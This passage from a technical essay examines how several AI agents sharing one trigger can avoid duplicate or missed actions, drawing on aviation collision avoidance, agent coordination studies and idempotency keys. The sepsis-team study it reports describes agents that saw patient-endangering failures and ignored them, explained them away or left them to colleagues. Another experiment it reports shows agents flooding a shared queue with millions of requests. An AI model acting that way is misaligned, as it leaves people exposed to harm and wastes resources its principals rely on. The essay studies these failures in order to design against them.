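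ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons for ranking the advisory first. The controller may not know about it, and the two crews' advisories are designed to work together. If one crew ignores its TCAS advisory, the other crew's advisory still stands. Likewise, if two AI agents have started on matching parts of a plan, an instruction that reaches only one of them should usually not override the plan.

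#### When a priority rule fails

Ranking instructions doesn't help someone who doesn't know that a higher-ranked one exists. At Überlingen, the controller repeated his instruction seven seconds after TCAS had contradicted it. The Boeing's captain was briefly alone at the controls and the radio channel was busy, so the crew did not report the advisory until 23 seconds after receiving it. BFU recommended developing a system to send advisories to controllers automatically. At the manufacturer, a rule that "discontinued" overrides all orders works only if the purchasing agent checks the part's status immediately before ordering, and even then the status can change between the check and the order.

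The higher-ranked instruction may also arrive after an agent has started acting on the other one. The Tupolev was already starting to descend when its crew received the TCAS advisory to climb. The BFU therefore recommended that the advisory take priority whether the controller's instruction comes before, during or after it. A pilot can follow a late advisory by reversing the descent, but an agent may already have sent a purchase order, so its priority rule should include cancelling the order where possible.

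TCAS could reverse an advisory, but only under strict conditions, partly because frequent changes would make pilots trust it less. One condition was that the planes already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Because both planes were descending, the conditions were never met. Simulations showed that a modification developed before the accident would have produced a reversal, which would have separated the planes if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

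Even a clear rule works only if people follow it. EUROCONTROL's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) used a year of radar data from the busy centre of European airspace. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reports that pilots followed only 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in response to 34%. FlightGlobal reports that EUROCONTROL acknowledged the study could not directly determine whether the incorrect responses made flying less safe.

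Pilots' own accounts are more favourable. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* describes a survey of 3,800 pilots, who reported not following 15% of advisories and doing the opposite in 6%. Some of the difference may come from pilots who responded too late or too weakly but believed they had complied. The main reason for not following an advisory, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. ICAO warns that the aircraft the pilot sees may not be the one that caused the advisory. An agent that trusts its own reading of the ledger over a higher-ranked colleague's decision could make a similar mistake.

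The ranking also has to cover a third instruction. ICAO ranks warnings about a stall, windshear or the ground above TCAS, so a crew may have a good reason not to follow its half of the plan, and the other crew may not know this.

Finally, a rule that gives one party authority can leave nobody able to act when that party cannot be reached. Controllers in Karlsruhe received an automatic warning about the two planes more than two minutes before the collision, but Zurich controlled the planes, and the rules required Karlsruhe to coordinate with Zurich before intervening. They tried to phone Zurich eleven times, but maintenance work had disconnected Zurich's direct lines, and nobody answered after the lines came back. BFU agreed with the decision not to broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, because a broadcast would have broken the rules, confused everyone and very probably not prevented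 the collision. If a principal gives one agent authority over the others, it should also specify what the others may do when they cannot reach that agent.

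## Letting the agents settle among themselves who acts

The manufacturer's agents are capable language models, so the principal might tell them that one order is enough and let them decide who places it. People often manage this by guessing what a colleague will do or by exchanging a few messages. Agents' success depends partly on the model, but one limit applies to every model.

### The limit for identical agents

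Suppose that n agents notice the shortage at the same moment. They run on the same model with the same prompt, and they have no names and no way to exchange messages. Nothing in one agent's context sets it apart, so an argument that leads one agent to order will lead them all to order. They can act differently only by chance. If each orders with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of exactly one order is

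np(1 − p)^(n − 1)

The slope of this expression has the same sign as 1 − np, so the chance is highest at p = 1/n. At that value the outcomes are:

| Agents | Exactly one acts | Nobody acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 44.4% | 29.6% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 32.8% | 26.3% |
| 10 | 38.7% | 34.9% | 26.4% |

Adding agents makes the result worse, mainly because it becomes more likely that nobody orders.

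Choosing p = 1/n treats a duplicate and a missed order as equally harmful. If D is again the harm from a duplicate and M the harm from a missed action, and a third copy does no further damage, the expected harm is lowest at

p = M / (M + (n − 1)D)

If any of three agents can make a payment, and a duplicate payment is ten times as harmful as a missed one (D = 10M), each agent should pay with probability 1/21, and in 86% of cases nobody pays. For an alert where a miss is 100 times as harmful as a duplicate (M = 100D), each agent should send it with probability 98%, and people will almost always receive it more than once.

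Agents do better if they can see one another's actions and try again whenever nobody has acted. If three agents each have a 5% chance of acting per round, about 95% of shortages end in a single order. But this takes seven rounds on average, and each round has to last longer than the check-then-act gap. With a gap of 45 seconds, the manufacturer would wait about five minutes on average for an order to be placed.

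Without randomness, identical agents can't agree on which of them should act, even if they exchange messages. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical deterministic processors in a symmetric network cannot elect a leader. In a ring of processors running the same program in step, all start in the same state, send and receive the same messages, and move to the same new state. This repeats at every step, so if one declares itself the leader, they all do. *LoopBench* (2025), which tests whether agents in a ring can choose colours that differ from their neighbours', left simple deterministic rules out of its comparison for this reason.

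Language models usually have some randomness, because the software picks each word from a range of likely ones. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, worked out how much this can help. If N agents each choose one of K options from the same probability distribution, the chance that they all choose different options is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

For two agents and the two options "order" and "leave it", this gives 50%, as in the table. The bound depends only on N and K, so it holds for any model, shared prompt or amount of randomness. A more capable model cannot do better without information that tells the agents apart.

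### A name and a rule for using it

The manufacturer's agents do have such information, since each has a name and a job. With the rule "the lowest-numbered agent acts", exactly one agent places the order, as long as all of them are present and know the rule.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of naming agents in a simulation where two copies of a model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had to collect eight targets in ten steps. If both chose the same target, neither got it. The prompt told the agents to work out how to divide the targets and to take the share that matched their role. With randomness turned off, they succeeded in 0.7% of episodes when nothing distinguished them, 92.7% when they were named A0 and A1, and 100% when they were named Leader and Follower. Raising the randomness without adding names never brought success above 13%.

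Naming the agents did little without instructions on how to divide the targets. In a similar test without those instructions, agents called Leader and Follower still completed no episodes when randomness was off. The names distinguished the agents but didn't determine who should take which target. The manufacturer's agents have the same problem if their instruction doesn't connect their job titles to the order.

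Asking each agent to predict the other's choice helped less than asking for a division. At a moderate level of randomness, prediction succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 99% for division. An agent that predicts a copy of itself mostly repeats its own reasoning. Its predictions were right more than 90% of the time when both agents had to choose the same target, but only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different ones.

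A ranking rule can also fail when an agent is missing. If the warehouse agent ranks first and its notification gets lost, the purchasing agent will leave the order to the warehouse agent, which doesn't know about the shortage. The principal could change the rule to "the lowest-numbered agent *present* acts", but then every agent needs to know which agents are present. If two agents disagree about that, both may order, just as two copies of Alertmanager both send a notice when the network splits.

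### Guessing a convention

Without an explicit rule, agents may still try to guess what the others would consider natural. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal for free by turning a light on or off, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Removing the wall is the best choice because the players have never agreed what the light means.

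Most frontier models used the light anyway. In one game, two models each treated their own guess about its meaning as a shared convention. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning was better, then decided that "on" usually stands for the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, considered it natural that "on" meant the dog.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. It seems to have assumed that a copy would find the same meaning natural, although its own choices weren't consistent. More capable models weren't reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B usually played correctly, but a much larger Qwen model did not. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often with more reasoning effort, but the recent GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

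Agents at the manufacturer could misread each other in the same way. If the assistant writes "P is low, looking into it", the assistant may mean that it is checking the figures, while the warehouse agent takes the note as a promise to order.

Hayler and colleagues also tried giving the models a short shared instruction to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. This reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. However, it made the models choose the safe option even in games where they could have developed a convention as they played. When agents share a trigger, there may be no safe option, because leaving the order to others can also do harm.

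Recent models do better in simpler games. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that it was playing against a copy of itself. Each player made one move, and the players could not exchange messages. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, and 0 matched the game-theoretic baseline for players who choose independently. In games where the two players gain by choosing differently, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to pick the same option. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

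That score is consistent with the limit for identical agents. The two copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, so GPT-5.6 Luna could have used the numbers, or the players' places in the payoff table, to decide who took which option. If so, it found a rule like "lowest-numbered agent" by itself. We don't know whether strong models also manage this in larger groups. To save money, Sinishaw and colleagues tested games with four to six agents only on open-weight models. When these games had three options, nearly all of the models fell below the baseline in most of them.

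### Agents that think alike

Agents in real use may make more similar choices than a principal expects, even though their different conversations and tasks should add variety. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time to build a game together, 18 of them each created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, each agent in a group was free to build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program even though they could talk to one another.

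Similar habits can overload whatever the agents are watching. When Anthropic had agents share a job queue with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with programs that checked it 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Such habits also make it risky to let a model supply the randomness. If the principal writes "order with a probability of one third", nothing ensures that the agents' choices are independent or that a third of them are to order, so ordinary software should draw the random number.

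Mixing models from different makers helps somewhat. When Yuan and colleagues replaced one of the two Qwen agents with Google's Gemma-4-26B, the success rate at dividing targets rose from 41% to 53% for agents with no coordination instructions, and from 73% to 79% for agents that predicted each other. Agents that followed the division rule succeeded every time.

Mixing models from different providers may help only modestly. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes a study of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The similarity was strongest among the largest and most accurate models. The study looked at errors on test questions rather than decisions about who should act, but it suggests that using different providers doesn't ensure different choices.

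Differences between agents can also do harm. Yuan and colleagues gave one of two agents the list of targets in reverse order. Agents without coordination instructions then divided the targets in 95% of episodes, up from 41%. But when the task required both to choose the same target, their success rate fell from 97% to zero. The manufacturer needs both kinds of behaviour, because its agents have to agree on which shortage they are dealing with but take different roles in responding to it.

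### Talking before acting

Messages can help agents agree if the agents have enough time to respond. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested this in *DPBench* with the dining philosophers, a classic computing problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, each holds one fork and waits for another, a standstill called a deadlock.

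When all five agents acted simultaneously and without messages, deadlocks were common:

| Agent | Runs | Deadlocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% |
| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% |

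The intervals are wide, so the order of the models is uncertain. No model had a lower observed rate than random choice, which benefits from treating the five philosophers differently by accident. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Change | Runs | Deadlocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85.0% | 64.0–94.8% |
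| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 70.3–94.7% |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0–16.1% |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours' actions | 20 | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% |
| Ordering rule in the prompt | 20 | 0% | 0–16.1% |

One round probably fails because each agent learns what the others planned, but not how they will respond to the messages they have just read. All five may change their plans in the same way. Further rounds let them notice this and settle on different actions. Llama 4 Maverick did no better with one round, deadlocking in 28 of 30 runs.

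The ordering rule told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. It worked as well as three rounds of messages and required no extra model calls, whereas the messages multiplied the number of calls by four to five. A principal who can write such a rule in advance therefore has little reason to let the agents negotiate.

*DPBench* measures deadlock, not duplication. Its simulation gives a contested fork to the lower-numbered philosopher, so two philosophers can never hold the same fork, but nothing comparable stops two of the manufacturer's agents from each sending a purchase order. Even with three rounds of messages, the philosophers did what they had announced only 76% of the time. If the purchasing agent promises to leave the order to another agent and then orders anyway, the manufacturer gets 200 parts.

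All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may need fewer messages, but an agent that missed the conversation still wouldn't know the result. If the warehouse agent and the assistant agree at 10:00 who will order, the purchasing agent may find the shortage at 10:01 without knowing about the agreement. The agents therefore have to record the result where every agent that arrives later will look. Two pairs of agents could still record different results at the same moment unless the record is written atomically, which makes it a claim.

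### Each agent leaves it to another

Agents can also be too willing to wait. When the philosophers took turns, so their actions could no longer collide, Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of runs. It spent about 36% of its moves in those runs waiting, and many runs reached the time limit before everyone had eaten.

In larger projects, an agent may hold back because a problem lies outside its assigned task. Social psychologists call the human version diffusion of responsibility, a term from 1960s experiments on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of Claude models. A project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For comparison, a single agent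 did the whole job.

The task had two goals that nobody could meet together. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so treating the required 27 would cost $108,000 even if discharging the others were free. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the software caught. Each model's team scored lower than the same model working alone:

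| Model | Change in safety score, team against single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 percentage points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 |

A single agent usually ran the finished software on real data, noticed that it missed patients and tried to fix it. Teams did this less often. Some agents never tested more than their own part, and others saw the failures but ignored them, explained them away or left them to a colleague. Across all five models, 84% of the gap was statistically accounted for by whether anyone tested the software, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this share isn't a causal estimate, because they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them.

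The remedies they tried differed mainly in who was responsible:

- Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, restored the score for three of the five models and helped less consistently for the other two.
- Adding a written statement of the safety requirements to the safety lead brought the teams back to the level of a single agent for every model. The document alone gave a smaller and less consistent improvement.
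- Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't reliably help. Neither did having agents review each other's work or report concerns to the manager.
- A group chat helped Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview to some extent.

The failure of shared responsibility is the most relevant result for the manufacturer, which has given all three agents the same instruction. An agent that knows the others have it too has reason to expect one of them to order. Naming one agent, as the safety lead did, removes that reason.

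The comparison is limited because the programmers had separate tasks, and nobody had told them "if the software misses patients, fix it". Agents with an explicit trigger may be less inclined to ignore it. The size of the effect also varies with the task. In a second experiment, where teams built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing, discovery and fixing explained little of the gap in that experiment. A model that does well in one kind of team may do badly in another, and tests of a single agent don't predict either result.

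### Should the models or the software prevent conflicts?

Yang and colleagues argue that developers should treat many failures of multi-agent systems as concurrency faults and prevent them with software underneath the models. They note that the agents share data that any of them can change. A model may take minutes to reason, and the data it read can become outdated in that time. The joint result can then be wrong even if each agent reasons correctly, so improving the reasoning doesn't address the cause. They limit the argument to agents that share changeable data. Agents with separate inputs are more likely to fail because of poor planning or communication.

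Some of their evidence compares the same kind of work with and without such software. CAID, a system for programming agents, gives each agent its own copy of the project and checks for conflicts when it merges their work. It succeeded on 63.3% of tasks. When the agents shared one copy, they succeeded on 55.5%, slightly below the 57.2% for a single agent. Another system, CodeR, resolved 22% of software issues with a graph of which tasks depend on which, and 10% without it.

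Their counts of past failures are less convincing. They trace the 36.9% of failures that one study classed as "inter-agent misalignment" to outdated readings and inconsistent data, but agents can also ignore or misunderstand each other when the data is correct. As in the sepsis teams, an agent can see a dangerous fault and leave it to another. That agent already has current data, and a lock wouldn't make it act. So the concurrency argument explains duplicate orders better than missed ones.

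#### Relying on better models

The strongest reply is that future agents will learn to coordinate during training. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that today's reliance on elaborate prompts won't last. Training could give every copy of a model the same conventions, such as leaving a purchase to the agent whose job is closest to purchasing. Yang and colleagues object that the necessary training data doesn't exist, but also recommend training models in simulations with several agents, which would produce that data.

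Newer models show signs of progress. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, working in teams of 80, proposed hundreds of code changes but merged few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely by staying out of each other's files. Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged most of its changes and also worked on shared files. Anthropic still concluded that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence".

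Training can teach agents a convention for who acts, but an agent still can't see an order that another agent hasn't sent yet. A model could learn to check again just before ordering, which would shorten the gap between checking and ordering but not eliminate it. It could also learn to record a claim before starting work. This would work better, but the agent would depend on a database that accepts only one claim. Models from different makers may also learn different conventions, as the disagreement between Gemini and GPT-5.2 over the light suggests.

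#### Relying on ordinary database tools

Yang and colleagues argue that agents reason too long for the methods databases have used for decades to handle simultaneous users. An agent that holds a lock while it reasons can block all the others for minutes. If the agents instead work freely and the database rejects conflicting results at the end, minutes of expensive reasoning may be wasted.

This reply applies to locks held throughout an agent's reasoning, but not to a claim made before the reasoning starts. For part P, the database could accept one record per shortage and reject any others. The insert takes milliseconds, and an agent whose insert is rejected can stop before doing much work. This doesn't require the database to interpret the agents' language or the agents to reason about concurrency.

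The case for ordinary tools is therefore strong when the agents share a simple trigger. It is weaker when they can't tell whether they have found the same shortage, when the action takes effect in someone else's system, or when an agent can order without first claiming the task. Yang and colleagues themselves suggest building on existing databases and version control, so the disagreement is mostly about how much developers have to adapt these tools.

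#### Relying on eventual agreement

A principal could also accept that agents will sometimes conflict and let them resolve the conflicts afterwards. This suits work that people can easily compare and discard. When two Worktrunk workflows proposed the same bug fix, the maintainer only had to merge one of them, and a system that prevented every such duplicate might have taken more work than it saved. Agents that don't wait for each other also keep working when one crashes or the network fails.

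The objection from Yang and colleagues, that agents can act on an invalid state before the copies of the data agree, matters less if the action can be reversed. If the supplier accepts cancellations for an hour, the manufacturer could let both agents order, have them compare their orders within that hour, and use a fixed rule to decide which order to cancel, since without one both agents might cancel. A payment or an email to a customer usually takes effect too quickly for this. The customer would already have received two emails by the time the agents agreed on what had happened.

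## Actions that are safe to repeat

If both agents order, the manufacturer can cancel one order later, but only while the supplier still accepts cancellations. The manufacturer could instead make the second order harmless. The purchasing agent would still send its order at 10:01:15, but only 100 parts would arrive. Such an action is idempotent, meaning it has the same effect whether it happens once or several times.

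In mathematics, a function f is idempotent if applying it again to its own result changes nothing:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

The *Idempotent Receiver* pattern in *Enterprise Integration Patterns* applies the same idea to messages that may arrive more than once. Helland explains in *The I's Have It* (2019), citing his 2012 article *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition*, that doing idempotent work at least once has the same result as doing it exactly once. A system that can promise only at-least-once execution therefore still gives the principal what they wanted.

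### Setting a value instead of adding to it

Let x be the number of units of P on order. "Add an order of 100" is f(x) = x + 100, so two agents starting from 0 end up with 200. "Set the open order for P to 100" is f(x) = 100, which gives 100 however often the agents repeat it. Developers can rewrite many actions this way:

| Repeating it adds something | Repeating it changes nothing |
|---|---|
| Add an order for 100 units of P | Set the open order for P to 100 |
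| Add a row for P to the parts list | Add a row for P, or update the row if it exists |
| Start a new release of the website | Make version 5 the running version |
| Add the comment "P is discontinued" | Set the status of P to "discontinued" |

HTTP, the protocol that web services use, makes the same distinction. Its current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), defines PUT requests, which replace something's content with given content, and DELETE requests as idempotent. POST requests, which often create something new, are not idempotent. PATCH requests, which change part of something, may or may not be, according to MDN's *Idempotent*.

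In HTTP, a method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. The server may still log each request separately. More importantly, the definition covers only identical requests. If one agent sets the open order to 100 and another sets it to 120, the order ends up at whichever value was set last.

Makers of tools for AI agents can also mark a tool as safe to repeat. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, has an optional hint for this. The hint is off by default, so when it is absent, an agent's software should assume that repeating a call is unsafe. It covers only calls with the same arguments, and nothing enforces it. The protocol's maintainers tell developers not to rely on such hints unless they trust the server that provides them.

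Even a truly idempotent action can do harm if something else happens between its two executions. In *Faux idempotence*, engmark warns that trying to apply X twice usually results in X, then Y, then X. Suppose the warehouse agent sets the open order to 100 at 10:00:50, and ten seconds later a manager cancels it because a new design will replace P. The purchasing agent, still working from its old reading, sets the order to 100 again at 10:01:15 and undoes the manager's decision. This rarely happens when a program retries after a second, but it is much more likely when an agent acts minutes or hours after its reading.

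Some actions can't be expressed as setting a value. Each email, payment or phone call has a new effect on another person, and the manufacturer can't set the supplier's bank balance to the right figure. A payment can still be safe to repeat if the instruction identifies it, as in "pay invoice 4711 unless someone has already paid it". In Helland's example, a bank recognises a cheque by its number and pays it only once. But if two employees each write a cheque for the same invoice, the numbers differ and the bank pays both. Two AI agents can easily pay an invoice twice in the same way.

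An email service can detect a repeated request in a similar way. A phone call is harder to make safe to repeat, because the person called notices the repeat only after answering.

### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. If the supplier accepted such keys, an order would go through these steps:

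1. The agent sends the order together with a key.
2. The supplier's system inserts a record with that key and the status "in progress" into a table that allows each key only once. The insert is atomic.
3. If the insert succeeds, the system places the order and saves the result with the key.
4. If the insert fails, another request has already used the key. The system returns the saved result or, if the other request is still running, replies that it is in progress.

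*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a standard HTTP header for idempotency keys. A receiver should answer a repeated request with error code 409 while the first is still running, and with the original result once it has finished. The draft went through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, but the October 2025 version expired in April 2026. Stripe, Adyen and several other payment companies already use a header with the proposed name, while PayPal and others have their own variants.

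#### Why the insert must come first

A developer might have the system look up the key and insert it only if it is missing. This brings the original race back inside the supplier's system:

| Time after 10:01 | Warehouse agent's request | Purchasing agent's request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Finds no record of the key | |
| 2 ms | | Finds no record of the key |
| 4 ms | Inserts a record and places an order | |
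| 6 ms | | Inserts a record and places an order |

The gap is now 4 milliseconds instead of 45 seconds. If the two requests arrived at random moments within the same minute, a duplicate would get through about once in 7,500 shortages. That rate may be acceptable for ordering parts, but probably not for a bank that handles millions of payments. With a uniqueness rule, the insert at 6 milliseconds fails, so the purchasing agent's request places no order.

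In *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres*, Brandur looks up the idempotency key before inserting it, all inside a serializable transaction, so the database aborts one of two concurrent requests with the same key.

AWS's advice for agents, in *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, is less clear on this point. AWS tells developers to look for a saved result, run the operation if there is none, and then record the result with a conditional write, so that two parallel retries can't both create a record. If developers follow those steps literally, both retries can still run the operation before either records a result. Foojay's *Your Agent's Tool Calls Will Run Twice* (2026), by an engineer who builds agents at Amazon Advertising, puts the conditional write first. Only the request whose write succeeds runs the tool, and the other waits for the result.

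#### A crash while the request is in progress

If the supplier's system stops between inserting the key and saving the result, the record stays "in progress". Every later request with that key gets the same reply, and nobody orders the parts.

Brandur solves this by storing when a request started work and letting another request take over after a timeout. The timeout has to be longer than the slowest working attempt, or both requests will run. Brandur also divides the work into phases. In the example, a transport company creates a ride, charges the customer through Stripe and emails a receipt. The system saves a recovery point after each phase, in the same transaction as the phase's own changes, so a retry continues from the last recovery point.

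The system can still crash after Stripe has charged the customer but before saving a record of the charge. It then sends the charge again when it retries, which is safe only if the retry uses the same key as the first request. Each system in a chain therefore depends on the next one accepting keys, and a crash can lead to a duplicate action at the first one that doesn't. Brooker (2014) knows of no general solution for all side effects and suspects that none exists, but considers idempotence the simplest approach that works well in practice.

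Receivers also differ in how they treat failures. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the older version of Stripe's interface saves the first result once execution has begun, even if it is a server error, and returns it to every retry. In the newer version, Stripe tries to complete the failed work when it receives a retry. In the approach described in Ripple's *Idempotency*, the system deletes the record after a failure so that a retry starts afresh.

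These rules matter more when agents share a key. If the warehouse agent's order fails and the supplier saves the error, the purchasing agent gets the same error, so its attempt can't serve as a backup. Deleting the record avoids this but is safe only if the failed request had no effect. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the outcome of a server error as unknown and to look for the charge before trying again with a new key.

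### Keys that two agents have in common

Developers mostly design keys for retries, where one sender repeats its own request. Jena and Dalal and Stripe all recommend a random identifier, which works if the sender creates the key once and reuses it for every retry. AWS warns that generating a new key for each retry defeats the purpose, and recommends computing the key from the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the contents of the request.

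Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use this formula:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash function turns text into a short code, and almost any change to the text gives a different code. The payload is the content of the request, and the timestamp bucket is the period in which the agent acts, such as a particular minute.

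With this formula, the manufacturer's agents would produce two keys for one shortage:

| Ingredient | Warehouse agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | warehouse | purchasing |
| Action | order | order |
| Payload | "100 x P, standard delivery" | "100 units of part P" |
| Minute | 10:00 | 10:01 |

The supplier treats the two requests as unrelated and sends 200 parts. Leaving the agent's name out of the key would not make the keys match, because the wording and the minute also differ. Two requests that arrive d seconds apart fall into different periods of B seconds with probability d/B, as long as d is less than B. These two orders are 25 seconds apart, so with one-minute periods the probability is 42%. Longer periods make a mismatch less likely but increase the chance that two real shortages share a key.

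The key therefore has to come from the trigger and the occurrence, not from the agent, the wording or the clock. The trigger's name alone isn't enough. If the key were "reorder-P", the supplier would accept one order and then treat the order for every later shortage as a repeat for as long as it kept the key. Foojay describes the same problem when agents have good reason to repeat a step, and avoids it by adding an identifier for each planned run. But two agents that plan their runs separately would get different identifiers, and therefore different keys.

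For part P, the manufacturer could use the number of the most recent order for the part. Suppose that was order 311, which has arrived. Any agent that finds the stock low and no order open builds the key "reorder-P:311":

| Situation | Key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse agent finds the shortage | reorder-P:311 | The supplier creates order 312 |
| The purchasing agent, which read the records before order 312 existed, also orders | reorder-P:311 | The supplier returns order 312 |
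| The stock rises to 11 and falls to 9 while order 312 is open | None | The condition is false, so no agent orders |
| Someone cancels order 312 while the stock is 8 | reorder-P:312 | The supplier creates order 313 |

This gives one order for each occurrence, even with repeated falls and cancelled orders, where several older methods failed. An agent with an old reading also does less harm, because it sends an old key that the supplier recognises.

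The purchasing agent must get the open-order status and the latest order number from a single query of the same database. Otherwise, it might read "no open order" at 10:00:30 but look up the latest order number only at 10:01, find 312, build the key "reorder-P:312" and place a duplicate. Ordinary software should build the key, since a language model may vary the spelling or add something to it.

Other triggers already have an identifier. Nylas uses the ID of the incoming email as the key, and Stripe suggests using the ID of a shopping cart to stop a customer from submitting an order twice. For the instruction "if a customer seems upset, ask a manager to call", the key might be the number of the support conversation, if one call per conversation is enough for the principal.

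Shared keys prevent duplicate orders only if the agents also share an account. Brandur's table treats the same key from two user accounts as two different keys. Jena and Dalal recommend something similar, because an attacker who guesses another customer's key might otherwise retrieve that customer's stored results. This protection is useful here because "reorder-P:311" is easy to guess. But if the manufacturer's agents had separate accounts with the supplier, their identical keys would not match and both orders would go through.

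### One key, two quantities

Suppose the warehouse agent orders 100 units with the key "reorder-P:311", and the purchasing agent, which has read a sales forecast, orders 120 with the same key. Most receivers refuse the later request. Stripe has returned an error in such cases since September 2015, according to *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters*. Before that, it returned an error only if the key had been sent to a different part of its interface. Ripple also rejects mismatches, and Jena and Dalal propose a separate error code, 422, for them.

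Refusing prevents the double delivery, but the purchasing agent must still interpret the error message. *17534*, the messaging company Twilio's help page for this error, suggests either resending the identical contents or using a new key for a different request. That is sensible advice for a programmer who reused a key by accident, but an agent that responded by sending its order under a new key would order another 120 units. Stripe more cautiously tells developers to establish that the original operation neither succeeded nor is still running before they send a changed request under a new key.

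When agents share a trigger, a mismatch usually means that another agent has already responded. The agent should look up the existing order and, if 120 still seems right, propose changing it. Otherwise the earlier request sets the quantity, as with other conflicting responses.

Jena and Dalal also allow a receiver to compare only selected fields, by computing a fingerprint (a short code for recognising the same contents) from them. The supplier could include the part number and quantity but leave out the free-text note, so that changing "urgent" to "please hurry" in a repeated order would not cause an error. If it also left out the quantity, a purchasing agent that changed its order from 100 units to 120 would receive the confirmation for 100, and might not notice.

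The simplest remedy is to have software fill in the order from a template and let the agents decide only whether to send it. The template could set the quantity because the manufacturer's instruction already fixes it at 100.

### How long a key has to last

Receivers delete old keys to save space, and a request with a deleted key counts as new. How long receivers keep keys varies widely. Chargebee, a billing service, recognises repeats for 30 minutes. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in the older version of its interface and states a period of 30 days for the newer one. Jena and Dalal let each receiver choose the period but require it to publish its policy.

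Keeping the key for a day is usually enough for a retry. When several agents might place the same order, the key has to outlast the longest delay between the original order and the last attempt by an agent acting on an old reading. Thirty minutes is too short for the rare Claude Code turns that last more than 45 minutes. A day covers an order that an agent prepares at 5 p.m. and a manager approves at 9 the next morning, but not one that waits 64 hours, from Friday at 5 p.m. until Monday at 9 a.m. If another agent's order went through on Friday evening, the supplier may have deleted the key by Monday and would accept the duplicate.

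Helland explains that banks avoid this problem with cheques by requiring each one to clear within a year of its date. A bank can then discard the numbers of older cheques, since it would refuse them anyway. Similarly, the manufacturer's software could refuse to send any order based on a reading older than the period for which the supplier keeps keys. The agent would then have to read the ledger again, and would find the order that the other agent had placed.

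### Measured effects

Li proves that keys can solve the problem of retries that checking alone could not. If a receiver carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats, a sender can achieve exactly one execution by repeating the request with the same key until it gets a confirmation. The receiver's rule prevents a second execution, and the repetition ensures at least one. The proof assumes that the receiver keeps every key permanently and that somebody keeps retrying.

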